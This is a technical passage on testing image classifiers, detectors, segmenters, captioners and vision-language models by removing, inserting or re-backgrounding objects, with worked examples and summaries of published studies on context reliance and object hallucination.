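The simplest control for removing an object is to remove an equal patch of background. After removing a computer mouse from a photograph of a desk, for example, the tester moves the mask to a bare part of the desk and runs the same inpainter. If the "keyboard" score drops as much as it did when the mouse was removed, the original drop probably had little to do with the mouse. The patch should match the mouse's region in size, distance from the keyboard and difficulty of inpainting. Plain desk is easier to fill than a cluttered corner, and using a patch that is easier to fill makes the mouse look more important than it is.

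As a control for an insertion, the tester can cut the object out and paste it back in the same place. The arrangement of the scene is unchanged, so any change in the prediction must come from the cutting and pasting. This works only if the object goes through the same resizing, blending or regeneration as in the real test. With a hard-edged mask and no other processing, pasting the object back reproduces the original photograph exactly, so the control can't show whether editing affects the prediction.

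Repeating the edit with a different editing tool shows whether the result depends on the tool. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a program that explains a prediction by hiding parts of the picture, with eight different hiding colours. For ResNet-50, the regions LIME marked as important agreed between colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. Agreement between tools is reassuring only if they have different weaknesses, since two tools that both leave the object's shadow behind will agree because of that shared flaw.

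Often the best control is to compare two edited pictures with each other rather than with the original, as Shetty and colleagues do in their rule for classifiers. *Noise or Signal* (2020) applies this idea to backgrounds. In one set of pictures, each object has a background from its own class, and in the other it has a random background. Both sets contain editing artefacts, so the difference in accuracy mostly reflects the backgrounds. That difference ranged from 6 to 22 percentage points across the models compared.

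Bersch and colleagues compared 953,862 composites, each made by pasting a cut-out object onto a background whose original object had been removed. They ranked the composites by how much the inserted object's class differed from that of the object it replaced. Across 35 models, accuracy averaged 14.5 percentage points lower in the group with the most different classes than in the group with the most similar. The researchers excluded from this figure the accuracy gap between the original photographs and the most similar group, because resizing and pasting may have caused part of it.

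Bersch and colleagues then looked for other explanations. Size, position and the other properties of the edits that they measured hardly varied with the ranking. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, differences in colour and brightness across the paste border had almost no effect. But some cut-outs are easier to recognise than others, and adjusting for that, together with placement, size and the difficulty of each background, reduced the fall to 9.9 points. Comparing edited pictures with each other therefore removes the artefacts they share, but both sets of pictures still need to contain the same objects. Even after these corrections, an object may stand out less against one background than another for purely visual reasons, and the researchers couldn't fully separate this from the mismatch in meaning.

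The last check uses unedited photographs. Shetty and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs with at least two objects and tested them on photographs with only one. They also used UnRel, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual situations. These photographs have no editing artefacts, but they differ in more than the object of interest. A keyboard photographed alone may be larger, sharper and more central than one on a crowded desk. Unedited photographs can therefore support or undermine the direction of a result, but not its exact size.

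### Subtracting the control

Suppose a tester wants to know how much a multi-label classifier's "keyboard" score depends on the mouse beside it. These numbers are invented:

| Picture | "Keyboard" score | Drop from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.80 | – |
| Mouse removed | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Equal patch of bare desk removed | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Removing the mouse lowered the score by 0.50. The control edit lowered it by 0.15 without touching the mouse, so 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 of the drop remains for the mouse. In general,

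effect of the object = (original − object removed) − (original − control) = control − object removed

The original score cancels out. Subtracting the control is the same as comparing two edited pictures, here 0.65 − 0.30.

The subtraction assumes that editing lowers the score by the same amount in both places and that this amount adds to the effect of losing the object. The first assumption fails if the fill behind the mouse is worse than the fill on bare desk. If the fill behind the mouse actually lowers the score by 0.25, only 0.25 of the drop can be attributed to the mouse. Using several control patches gives some idea of the uncertainty. If five patches gave scores of 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.70, the average would still be 0.65, but the estimate for the mouse would range from 0.30 to 0.40.

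The effects of removing an object and of leaving flaws in the edit may also not simply add together. A smudge on the desk might barely affect a classifier's "keyboard" score while the mouse is there to support that label, but lower the score once the mouse is gone. No control that leaves the mouse in place can detect this. Repeating the removal with a different editor might, because a cleaner fill would then give a noticeably higher score.

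The scale of the scores matters too, because a score that can't go above 1 or below 0 gets harder to move near either end. Testers can instead convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no such limits. The three scores then become 1.39, −0.85 and 0.62, and the mouse accounts for about two-thirds of the total drop, compared with 70% on the original scale. The two scales can differ much more when the original score is close to 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is 0.09 on the original scale, but in log-odds it is larger than the fall from 0.80 to 0.30.

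## Removal as a test: does the model use the object or its surroundings

Removing the object that a model is supposed to recognise tests whether the model uses that object, while removing an object beside it tests whether the model relies on the surroundings. In a photograph of a desk, the model's score for "keyboard" should fall when the keyboard is removed but not when the mouse is removed.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If it answers "keyboard" for every desk, it will pass when the mouse is removed and fail when the keyboard is. If it recognises keyboards only beside a mouse, it will fail when the mouse is removed but pass when the keyboard is.

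### Two relations and 38 edits

Tian and colleagues wrote these expectations as metamorphic relations. Let M(i) be the model's output for picture i, and let D measure how much two outputs differ:

removal relation: D(M(i), M(i without the object)) ≥ Δᵣ

preservation relation: D(M(i), M(i with only the object kept)) ≤ Δₚ

The thresholds Δᵣ and Δₚ set how large a change the tester requires or tolerates. "MR-1" is the preservation relation in the work's 2019 preprint but the removal relation in its 2021 journal version.

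The preservation test is harsher than removing a mouse from a desk because it replaces everything around the object at once. Of the preprint's 38 edits, 25 preserve the object and 13 remove it.

| Purpose | Edit | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Paste the object onto a new background and blur its border | 12 |
| Preserve | Merge the object into a new background with Poisson blending | 12 |
| Preserve | Turn the background grey and blur the object's border | 1 |
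| Remove | Fill the object's area with a flat colour and blur the border | 9 |
| Remove | Fill it with one of OpenCV's two inpainting methods | 2 |
| Remove | Fill it with the mean or median colour just outside the object | 2 |

These are crude edits by current standards, and the 12 backgrounds came from a web search for the word "background".

### The object-relevancy score

Tian and colleagues combine the results of all these edits into an object-relevancy score, which should be high if the model relies on the object. Suppose the correct label has probability p and rank j before the edit, and p′ and j′ afterwards. For an edit that removes the object,

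removal value = [max(0, p − p′) / p] × max(0, 1/j − 1/j′)

If "mouse" falls from a probability of 0.8 at rank 1 to 0.2 at rank 3, the first factor is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and the second is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The removal value is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5.

For an edit that preserves the object, the formula subtracts each of the two factors from 1:

preservation value = [1 − max(0, p − p′) / p] × [1 − max(0, 1/j − 1/j′)]

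The same fall now gives 0.25 × 1/3, or about 0.08. The preprint calls both values "distances" and states that the preservation distance should be 0 when nothing changes, but its formula gives 1 × 1 = 1 in that case. The preservation value therefore measures similarity, and high values are good in both formulas.

The program averages the values within each kind of edit, then across the kinds, so the single grey background counts as much as the 12 pasted ones combined. The final score is the mean of the removal average and the preservation average.

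Because the two factors are multiplied, the removal value is 0 whenever the top label stays the same, even if the classifier loses most of its confidence. For example, if the probability of "mouse" falls from 0.8 to 0.3 but "mouse" is still the top label, the second factor is 0.

Object detectors need a different formula because they output rectangles. The usual measure of a rectangle's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. When a picture contains several dogs, the program matches each detection to the annotated dog it overlaps most and edits only that dog. The removal value is the relative fall in IoU, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 gives 0.75. As printed, this formula ignores the label of the rectangle found after the edit, so a rectangle around the sofa could count as a dog that is still there.

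### What the preprint found

Tian and colleagues flagged a correct answer if the model was confident (a probability or IoU of at least 0.5) but the object-relevancy score was 0.5 or lower. Across ten ImageNet classifiers, this test flagged between 5.3% and 6.7% of the pictures whose official label was among the model's top five guesses. Across ten detectors, it flagged between 8.5% and 29.1% of correct detections. Because the formulas differ for classifiers and detectors, these figures don't establish that detectors rely more on context.

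The 0.5 threshold also flagged many answers that looked acceptable. Five undergraduates looked at a sample of flagged pictures together with explanations from LIME. Most of the students found the classifier's reasoning problematic in 53.8% of the cases with scores below 0.1, but in only 5.6% of those between 0.4 and 0.5, so low scores do seem to pick out suspicious answers. This check isn't independent, though, because LIME's explanations depend on the colour it uses to hide parts of the picture, as Jain and colleagues found.

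### A simpler test with a manual check

In the 2021 article, Tian and colleagues replace the score with a pass or fail, based on the flat-colour fills described earlier. They had tried DeepFill, but it left a pitcher partly recognisable and took about 15 seconds per picture.

The researchers tested 18 single-label classifiers on ImageNet and three multi-label classifiers on COCO, using only pictures that the models had classified correctly. Precision is the share of flagged cases, sampled from four of the models, that two graduate students confirmed.

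| | Single-label models | Multi-label models |
|---|---|---|
| Failed when the object was covered | 0.6–2.0% | 4.7–5.5% |
| Precision of that test | 64.1% | 78.2% |
| Failed when everything else was covered | 8.8–18.8% | 24.4–34.9% |
| Precision of that test | 96.4% | 86.5% |

Incomplete annotation caused most of the false alarms in the removal test. It matters less in the preservation test, because one remaining object is enough to make the label correct. For NASNetLarge, the single-label model with the most removal failures, the students confirmed 65% of the sampled failures, which lowers its failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.3%.

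The multi-label models faced stricter tests, which probably explains part of their higher failure rates. In the preservation test, the whole set of labels has to stay the same, so losing one label out of seven counts as a failure. In the removal test, the certainty of each label is |2p − 1|, where p is the label's probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a certainty of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0. If all the labels survive the edit, the model passes only if the certainty of every label falls.

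The two tests rank the single-label models in nearly opposite ways. NASNetLarge, the most accurate of the 18, had the fewest preservation failures but the most removal failures. MobileNet, the least accurate, had the most preservation failures but the fewest removal failures. This may be because flat patches disturb some models more than others. A model that keeps its answer whatever the tester covers will do well when the answer should stay the same and badly when it should change. So neither failure rate alone is a good measure of how much a model relies on context.

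Both kinds of failure were more common for small objects, such as the balls in sports photographs. Tian and colleagues suspect that models extract features from the background when the object is small. The edits may also contribute, since covering a tennis ball barely changes the photograph, and covering everything except the ball leaves almost only flat colour.

The failures depend partly on the model, since more than half of the flagged pictures caused failures in three or fewer of the 18 classifiers. Tian and colleagues also repeated the preservation test on all the pictures, including those that the models had got wrong. Accuracy on the original photographs was 41% to 49% for those that failed the test and 82% to 88% for the rest. A classifier is thus more likely to be wrong about a photograph when its answer depends on the background.

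### Comparing two removals

Shetty and colleagues compare two edited pictures with each other. For each object c in a photograph I, their rule is

S_c(I − c′) ≥ S_c(I − c) for every other object c′

Here S_c is the classifier's score for c, and the minus sign means that an inpainting network has removed an object.

They count violations in two ways. Suppose the "keyboard" score is 0.4 without the keyboard, 0.7 without the mouse, 0.8 without the cup and 0.2 without the monitor (invented numbers). The strict count records a violation because the score is lower without the monitor than without the keyboard. The mean count doesn't, because the scores for the three neighbour removals average about 0.57, which is above 0.4.

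On COCO photographs, a multi-label classifier built on the VGG-19 network violated the strict version in 34% of cases and the mean version in 24%. The rates varied greatly between objects. In one photograph, the raw "keyboard" score (which can exceed 1) was higher with the keyboard removed (4.67) than with the monitors removed (1.99). The classifier also reported skateboards and frisbees because there was a person in the picture, and a person because there was a kite.

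The computer mouse was the extreme case, with strict violations in about 95% of photographs. Yet the classifier seemed very good at recognising mice, with an average precision of 0.88 out of 1. Average precision measures how well it ranks pictures with a mouse above pictures without one. Mice usually appear next to keyboards and monitors in COCO, so a classifier that detects computer desks will often be right. Ordinary test photographs can't reveal the problem because mice usually appear next to the same objects in them.

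The inequality cancels some of the effects of editing, but not all. If the inpainter leaves part of the keyboard behind, S_c(I − c) will be too high and the classifier may appear to break the rule. Removing a monitor also replaces more of the picture than removing a keyboard, which a control edit of the same size could account for. Shetty and colleagues removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the picture, because their inpainter worked poorly on larger ones. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how much classifiers depend on a bed or a sofa that fills half the frame.

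### Roads, pavements and missing cars

Shetty and colleagues also tested UperNet, a semantic segmentation model, on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labels for 140 categories. They removed one object at a time and recorded how often the IoU of another category changed by more than a set threshold.

Some dependencies were harmless. Removing a plant changed the segmentation of its pot in 50% of pictures, often to "trash can", which is what an empty pot looks like. The dependence on cars was more serious. Removing them affected the segmentation of the road in 21% of pictures and of the pavement in 22%. In one example, the model labelled road as pavement.

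The researchers argue that the inpainter didn't cause these changes, because only a few pairs of categories showed large effects and a general fault would have affected them all. This rules out a fault common to every edit, but not one specific to cars, since the inpainter fills the gap left by a removed car with new road, which the model then has to label.

Unedited photographs give better support. The model's IoU on ADE20K pictures with cars was 0.86 for roads and 0.67 for pavements, compared with 0.68 and 0.40 on pictures without cars. Streets without cars may be harder to segment for other reasons, such as narrow lanes or unusual surfaces, but the drop is in the direction the removal test predicted.

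### Training on edited photographs

A natural remedy is to train the model on pictures with objects missing. Shetty and colleagues tried two versions for their classifier. In one, a program removes a random object from a training photograph and deletes its label, while the other labels stay. In the other version, the training program also penalises violations of the inequality. For each object c, the penalty is

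max(0, S_c(I − c) − lowest S_c(I − c′))

In the keyboard example it would be 4.67 − 1.99 = 2.68. It would be 0 if the classifier had ordered the pictures correctly.

| Training pictures | Strict violations | Mean violations | Average precision, COCO | Average precision, UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 34% | 24% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| With random removals | 32% | 22% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
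| With removals and the penalty | 25% | 14% | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The penalty cut violations most, as expected, since it trains the classifier on the same measure that the test reports, with the same inpainter. Strict violations for the mouse fell from 95% to 36%. The UnRel column is a fairer test because it uses 1,071 unedited photographs of objects in unusual situations. On those photographs, random removals did slightly better than the penalty, although they had hardly reduced violations.

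The order reversed when every training photograph contained at least two objects. Average precision on UnRel was then 0.46 with ordinary training, 0.49 with random removals and 0.51 with the penalty. Both remedies helped on real photographs in both experiments, but a lower violation rate didn't always come with a larger gain.

When the program removed objects at random, it often chose beds, sofas and mountains, leaving gaps it couldn't fill convincingly, and the segmentation model's average IoU on ADE20K fell from 0.377 to 0.320. The best version removed objects from categories that the model already segmented well and trained it not to label the gap as the removed object, which raised the average to 0.385.

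| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures where removing a context object affects the road | 21% | 9% |
| Pictures where removing a context object affects the pavement | 22% | 14% |
| Road IoU in photographs without cars | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Pavement IoU in photographs without cars | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Road IoU in photographs with cars | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Pavement IoU in photographs with cars | 0.67 | 0.65 |

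Most of the gap between streets with and without cars remained, so either the model still relied on cars or the streets without them were harder for other reasons.

*CFCamo* (2026) applies the same remedy to detectors of camouflaged objects, which should report nothing when no object is hidden. Removal suits this task well because it leaves an ordinary picture of a natural background.

### Removing objects from captioned pictures

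A captioning system describes a picture in a sentence, so there is no single label to compare. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ROME*, compare the sets of objects that two captions mention. They use two relations:

1. The caption of the edited picture should mention no object that was missing from the earlier caption, and any object that drops out should be one that the edit removed.
2. If the edit removes every object of one kind, the new caption shouldn't mention that kind.

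In one example, a photograph shows four vases in a stone window. After LaMa removed one, a captioning system described the rest as "balls". The removal added no balls to the picture, so the caption from before it, the caption from after it, or both were wrong.

The method makes many tests from few photographs because it compares edited versions with each other as well as with the original. A photograph with three objects has eight versions, from all three present to none. With n objects, there are 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs in which one version contains all the objects in the other and at least one more, which gives 19 pairs for three objects and 6,305 for eight. With at most two removals per picture, 226 photographs gave 9,250 pairs.

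Yu and colleagues tested a commercial Microsoft service and four research systems, and reported 9,121 suspected errors with a precision of 86% to 92%. People rated the edited pictures almost as natural as the originals (3.33 versus 3.56 on a scale from 1 to 4). The number of errors is a poor measure of how many separate faults the systems have, because one misread vase can appear in dozens of related pairs.

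The relation that forbids new objects can also be too strict. A caption doesn't have to list everything, so a system may reasonably mention a clock on the wall only after the sofa below it is removed. The relation about removing every object of one kind doesn't have this problem.

### Asking about an object that is no longer there

Vision-language models allow a more direct test, because one can ask them about the missing object. Moon and colleagues took 500 COCO photographs and made 1,727 edited versions, each with all objects of one kind removed. They used LaMa for the first edit, and people then repaired or discarded pictures with leftover shadows and fragments, since from a cat's tail, for example, both people and models could have inferred that there had been a cat.

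They asked each model "Is there a cat in this image?" before and after the removal, and sorted the pairs of answers into four groups.

| Before removal | After removal | Moon and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True understanding |
| Yes | Yes | Stubbornness (positive) |
| No | No | Stubbornness (negative) |
| No | Yes | Ignorance |

A fifth measure, indecision, covers the other test. It is the share of questions about other objects for which the model's answer switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right after the edit. The next table gives the results in per cent, where 7B and 13B are the models' sizes in billions of trained values.

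| Model | True understanding | "Yes" both times | Indecision | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra 7B | 52.7 | 31.2 | 5.7 | 84.5 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 33.5 | 51.3 | 5.2 | 82.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 32.6 | 61.3 | 5.6 | 79.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B | 24.6 | 72.1 | 7.0 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 24.3 | 72.0 | 6.4 | 74.9 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 11.1 | 84.4 | 6.1 | 71.5 |

Ordinary accuracy makes the models look much better because most of the questions concern objects that the edit didn't touch. Low indecision can also be misleading, because a model that answers "yes" to everything would have an indecision of 0. InstructBLIP 13B came fairly close to always answering "yes" about the removed objects.

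The published figures allow a rough check of whether the models were responding to the surroundings or just tended to say "yes". LLaVA-1.5 13B's precision and overall rate of "yes" answers imply that it wrongly said "yes" to about 34% of all questions whose right answer was "no". It did so for 72% of questions about objects that had just been removed from the picture. For Shikra, the two figures were about 12% and 32%. A general habit of saying "yes" can't explain that difference. The models were probably responding to scenes where the removed object would fit, or to traces of it that the human editors missed.

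These models date from 2023, but *HII-DPO* reported the same kind of error in newer models in 2026. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found that vision-language models often report an essential part of an object as visible after an editor has removed it. It tested five proprietary and five open models on pictures made mostly with Nano Banana 2. The collection is small and meant to show that the problem exists, so it can't establish how common the error is. Missing essential parts are also a hard case, because almost every training photograph of such an object would have shown the part in place.

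### Removal tests for longer answers

Other recent studies use removal where the right answer is less obvious. *What Do They See?* removes the detected objects from a driving scene one at a time, so a scene with 12 objects gives 12 edited pictures to compare with the original. This shows which objects the driving model responds to, but someone still has to decide which ones it should respond to.

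*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* uses a language model to label each removed object as linked or unlinked to the question. If the question is about a woman's sunglasses, a road sign would normally be unlinked, and removing it shouldn't change the answer. As a control, the study also runs the same editor with instructions to change nothing. The labels depend on the language model's judgement, and an object that seems unlinked can still be useful evidence about where a scene takes place.

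A model asked for a free description may also describe the same picture differently each time. Wen and colleagues therefore collected five descriptions of every picture from each model. Without repeats, a tester could mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the missing object.

### Finding the same errors in unedited photographs

All these results depend on edited pictures, so it is worth asking whether the same errors occur without editing. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched for ordinary photographs in which a vision-language model reports an object that isn't there. Their program works as follows:

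1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest an object, such as a leopard, without containing one.
2. The program uses these texts as search queries. In a second version, it uses a diffusion model to make a picture from each text and adjusts the picture until the vision-language model says "yes" to the leopard while an object detector finds none.
3. For each query, it fetches 20 similar photographs from ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of pictures from the web. It keeps those that fool the model and in which the detector finds no leopard.
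4. It fetches 50 more photographs like each of these, checks them in the same way and groups the successful ones.

The search covered 380 kinds of object and three models, and found more than 950,000 photographs in over 19,000 groups. People checked 3,800 of the photographs that the picture-based search found for one model, PaliGemma. The object was actually present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were unclear.

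Some of the groups fit the explanation from removal tests. PaliGemma reported water cannons in pictures of fireboats, which often carry them, and ptarmigans on bare mountainsides where the birds live. Other groups don't fit, such as the pictures of beads in which the model reported leopards, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern. A removal test would never have found this error, since it covers only objects that were in the original photograph.

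The photographs have no editing artefacts, but they have no matching versions to compare them with. A picture of a fireboat can't show whether the model responded to the boat, the water or the harbour. A removal test could separate these by deleting the boat. The large number of photographs also doesn't measure how often the models fail in normal use, because the program kept only failures.

The errors were partly specific to each model. Photographs that fooled one of the three searched models fooled Llama 3.2-VL 11% of the time on average, Qwen2-VL 18–19%, and one version of Prismatic 60%. The errors also depended on the wording of the question. Across 11 wordings, PaliGemma gave the false "yes" for 72% of its photographs on average, but for 31% when the question resembled the one in its training.

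Augustin and colleagues also built a benchmark from 1,341 photographs that had fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. The small model PaliGemma 2 correctly answered "no" for 41% of them, and GPT-4o-mini for 77%. PaliGemma 2 correctly answered "no" 97% of the time on POPE, an older set of yes-or-no questions about COCO photographs.

Some of POPE's labels are wrong. When the researchers examined 137 cases in which PaliGemma was marked wrong for reporting an object, the object was there in 25.5% of them. Moon and colleagues took the questions for their original photographs from POPE, so some answers they counted as wrong may have been right.

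Training PaliGemma on photographs the search had found raised its accuracy on the new benchmark from 56.4% to 68.0%, though the test pictures came from the same kind of search. On AMBER, a separate benchmark, its accuracy on questions about whether an object is present rose from 93.2% to 95.4%. On POPE it fell from 87.2% to 86.4%.

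## Insertion as a test: what a new object does to the rest of the picture

A removal test can only involve objects that were in the original photograph, but in an insertion test, the tester can put any object anywhere, including places where no training photograph shows it. If the new object doesn't cover any others, the right answer for those objects is known. A detector that found a chair, a cup and a book before the insertion should find them again. Tian and colleagues' preservation relation is the same requirement for one object when its surroundings change, whereas here it applies to every object that was already in the picture.

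### An elephant in a living room

Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted an elephant from one COCO photograph into another photograph, of a living room, without blending its border. They put the elephant in different places and ran an object detector on each version. The detector, Faster R-CNN with a network called NASNet, was the most accurate of the five they tested. It missed the elephant in several places and labeled it a chair in one. Its results for other objects in the room also changed, including objects that the elephant didn't overlap. It no longer detected a cup in some versions and a book in others, and it relabeled a chair as a couch.

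Losing the cup is the more surprising error, because people in Biederman's experiment also missed misplaced objects but had no extra trouble with the objects around them.

Because the living room was a hand-picked example, the researchers also drew pairs of photographs at random, cut a random object out of one and slid it across the other in steps of 10 pixels, which gave about a thousand versions of a typical picture. In one test, they pasted a keyboard into a photograph of hot dogs. The detector found the keyboard but now reported a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut. With the keyboard in another position, the detector reported a couch under the table. The published examples are the versions in which the detector reported the most new categories, so they don't show what happens at an average position.

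A small trial suggested that other kinds of vision software have the same weakness. Google's text-reading service read a sign as "dog bi" when the keyboard was in one place and "La Cop" when it was in another, although it was far from the sign both times.

### How often the other detections changed

To measure the effect on other objects, Rosenfeld and colleagues took 29 pictures and moved the inserted object in steps of 5 pixels. For each position, a program paired the rectangles found before and after the insertion, matching only rectangles with the same label and making the total overlap as large as possible. The score is

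S = (sum of the overlaps of all pairs) / max(detections after − 1, detections before)

Subtracting 1 allows for the inserted object. Suppose the detector first finds a sofa, a chair, a cup and a book. After the insertion it finds the elephant, the sofa, the chair and the book, and the rectangles around the three old objects overlap their earlier ones by 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90. The score is 2.85 / max(4 − 1, 4), or about 0.71.

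A position counts as affected if the match falls below a threshold. The table gives the percentage of affected positions at five thresholds.

| Positions included | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All, with labels ignored in the matching | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| New object covers at most 20% of any other object | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
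| New object covers no other object | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the inserted object affected other detections in 20.6% of positions, and in 4.5% when it covered nothing. High thresholds mostly pick up small shifts in the bounding boxes, which matter little in practice.

The 4.5% is hard to interpret exactly because the paper's text applies the threshold to the score S, while the table's caption applies it to the overlap of each pair of rectangles. If the threshold applies to S, the living room with the lost cup would count as unaffected, because 0.71 is above 0.5, and the 4.5% would leave out many crowded pictures in which a single object was lost. The formula can also hide a false detection. If the detector misses the elephant but reports an extra cup that isn't there, the subtraction cancels the cup.

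The paper also doesn't say whether the last two rows are percentages of the remaining positions or of all positions. If they are percentages of all positions, part of the drop from 20.6% to 4.5% reflects how few positions were left. There was no control edit either, so it is unclear how often a plain grey patch of the same size would have had the same effect.

### Copying an object within its own photograph

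To test whether the errors depend on unfamiliar pairs of objects, Rosenfeld and colleagues ran the same detector on four randomly chosen photographs, each with one of its own objects copied to a second place in the picture. The detector made similar errors. It labeled the foot of a copied cow near a television as a remote, and the base of a copied plant as a handbag or a cup when the plant was partly hidden and a person's hand was close by.

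The errors can therefore occur even without an unfamiliar pair of categories. But the experiment gives no error rates, and the copies were often partly hidden or oddly placed, so it can't show how much an unfamiliar pair adds to the problem.

### Possible causes of the distant errors

The simplest explanation is that the new object hides part of another one. This probably explains many of the errors, but it can't explain those that occurred when the new object was placed where it covered no other object.

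Another explanation involves the way detectors discard duplicates. A detector proposes many overlapping rectangles, keeps the one with the highest confidence and deletes those that overlap it too much. If the elephant hides part of a chair, the chair's rectangle may lose confidence and drop out. The detector then keeps a second rectangle that it would otherwise have deleted, and may delete a third, further away, that overlaps the second. A local change can therefore spread across the picture. But the chain starts with a covered object, so in this form the explanation can't account for the last row of the table either.

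The hard edges left by pasting are a third possible explanation. Every picture in the study had them, including the ones with copied cows and plants, so none of the comparisons tests their effect. Repeating the experiment with blended borders would test it.

Networks also shrink their internal grids by merging neighbouring values, a step called pooling. A shift of a few pixels can change which values remain. This may help explain why the elephant was detected in some positions and not others, but it is a weaker explanation for the effect on a cup across the room.

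The detector may also have learned which objects tend to appear together. In one picture it reported a person near the pasted keyboard, perhaps because keyboards in the training photographs often had people beside them.

Rosenfeld and colleagues think most of the errors come from what they call feature interference. A detector labels a rectangle using the matching part of its internal grid. That part contains background as well as the object, and each value in it also depends on pixels outside the rectangle. The researchers tested this explanation on a partly visible cat that another detector, YOLOv3, had labelled a zebra.

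| What remained of the picture | Label |
|---|---|
| Everything | Zebra |
| The contents of the cat's rectangle, with black outside it | Zebra |
| The cat's own pixels, with black everywhere else | Cat |
| The cat, with random noise outside the rectangle | Dog |

The change from "zebra" to "cat" shows that background pixels inside the rectangle had caused the wrong label, and the change from "cat" to "dog" shows that pixels outside the rectangle can also affect the label. However, the test used only one cat, and black or random surroundings can change a network's answer by themselves, so the result doesn't show that a sofa or an elephant would have the same effect as noise.

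The cat example also doesn't distinguish feature interference from learned context, since surrounding pixels would matter in both cases. Researchers could test this by pasting in the elephant and then a scrambled version with the same colours and outline. If the scrambled version caused just as many errors, the elephant's meaning would be irrelevant. The study doesn't include that comparison. Its data rule out covering as the only cause, but they don't show which of hard edges, context and interference contribute.

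### Choosing the object and the place with more care

Random pasting produces many odd pictures, and a developer may not care about them. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, describe a program called MetaOD that tries to make the insertions more ordinary:

1. A segmentation program cuts objects out of 1,000 COCO photographs. MetaOD discards the smallest 90% of the cut-outs in each category, because these are often blurred or incomplete.
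2. For a photograph that contains birds, it picks the bird whose pixels are most similar to theirs and resizes it to their average size.
3. It pastes the bird close to an existing object, without overlapping anything.
4. If the detector's other answers change, it moves the bird towards the centre of the existing objects and looks for further positions where the error persists.

The detector passes if its results for everything except the new bird match those for the original photograph. MetaOD ignores the result for the bird because a mistake there might be due to poor blending.

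Wang and Su chose where to insert objects based on a pilot study with 50 photographs, in which they inserted the same bird either near existing objects or at random positions. Errors occurred in 17.0% of the edited pictures when the bird was near an object and in 9.8% when it was placed at random. Feature interference would predict this difference, because the values a detector uses for a rectangle depend most on nearby pixels.

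In the main study, MetaOD tested four commercial services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, and four public detectors. Of 292,206 edited pictures, 38,345 (13.1%) caused errors, and the rates for individual detectors ranged from 10.5% to 15.6%. In the failures the researchers checked by hand, the detector had missed an object or reported one that was not there. They found no wrong labels or badly drawn rectangles.

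The 13.1% failure rate is slightly too high because it includes 9,386 pictures from step 4, which the program kept only if they caused an error. Without them, the published counts give 28,959 errors in 282,820 pictures, or 10.2%. That is still more than twice Rosenfeld and colleagues' 4.5% for positions where nothing was covered. The placement near other objects probably explains part of the difference. MetaOD's rule is also stricter, since a picture fails if even one of its many objects is lost.

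Some of these failures may be harmless. MetaOD uses the detector's output for the original photograph as the correct answer, so a false detection that disappears after the edit counts as an error. The detector can also stop reporting a real object if its confidence score was barely above the reporting threshold and fell slightly after the edit. To assess realism, the researchers compared edge directions in the original and edited pictures and found them 98% to 99% similar. Most of each picture was unchanged, so almost any small insertion would score well on that measure.

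Wang and Su also used the failures for training. After further training on 900 driving photographs, a detector scored 9.3 out of 100 on 100 test photographs. Adding 900 edited pictures that had caused errors raised the score to 10.5, while adding 900 edited pictures chosen without regard to errors lowered it to 8.6. The pasted objects had no labels in this training, so the detector in effect learned to ignore them. The test used only 100 photographs, so the gain may not hold elsewhere.

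### The same object in front of another background

The tests above measure how a new object affects the rest of the picture. *Noise or Signal* instead tests how the rest of the picture affects the new object, by swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9, a set of test pictures from nine broad classes such as dogs, insects and vehicles.

The classifier ResNet-50 was right on 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% of those with another background from the same class and 76.3% of those with a random background. Comparing only the first and last figures gives a drop of 19.9 percentage points, but 13.9 of these appear even when the background suits the class, so only 6.0 depend on the kind of background.

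Those figures are averages over random backgrounds. The researchers also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made a classifier name the background's class. The most effective insect background made the classifier answer "insect" for 52% of objects that weren't insects.

Training on pictures with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on the originals. The more accurate ImageNet classifiers were better at guessing the label from the background alone, but they tended to lose less accuracy when the background was wrong.

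These classifiers date from 2020 or earlier. Bersch and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026 in a wider range of classifiers, and replaced the choice between a suitable and a random background with a scale. A trained classifier stores a list of numbers for each class. If θ is the angle between the lists for two classes, their distance is

distance = 1 − cos θ

For the lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the distance is 0.2. The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale, averaged them, and ranked their composites by the average.

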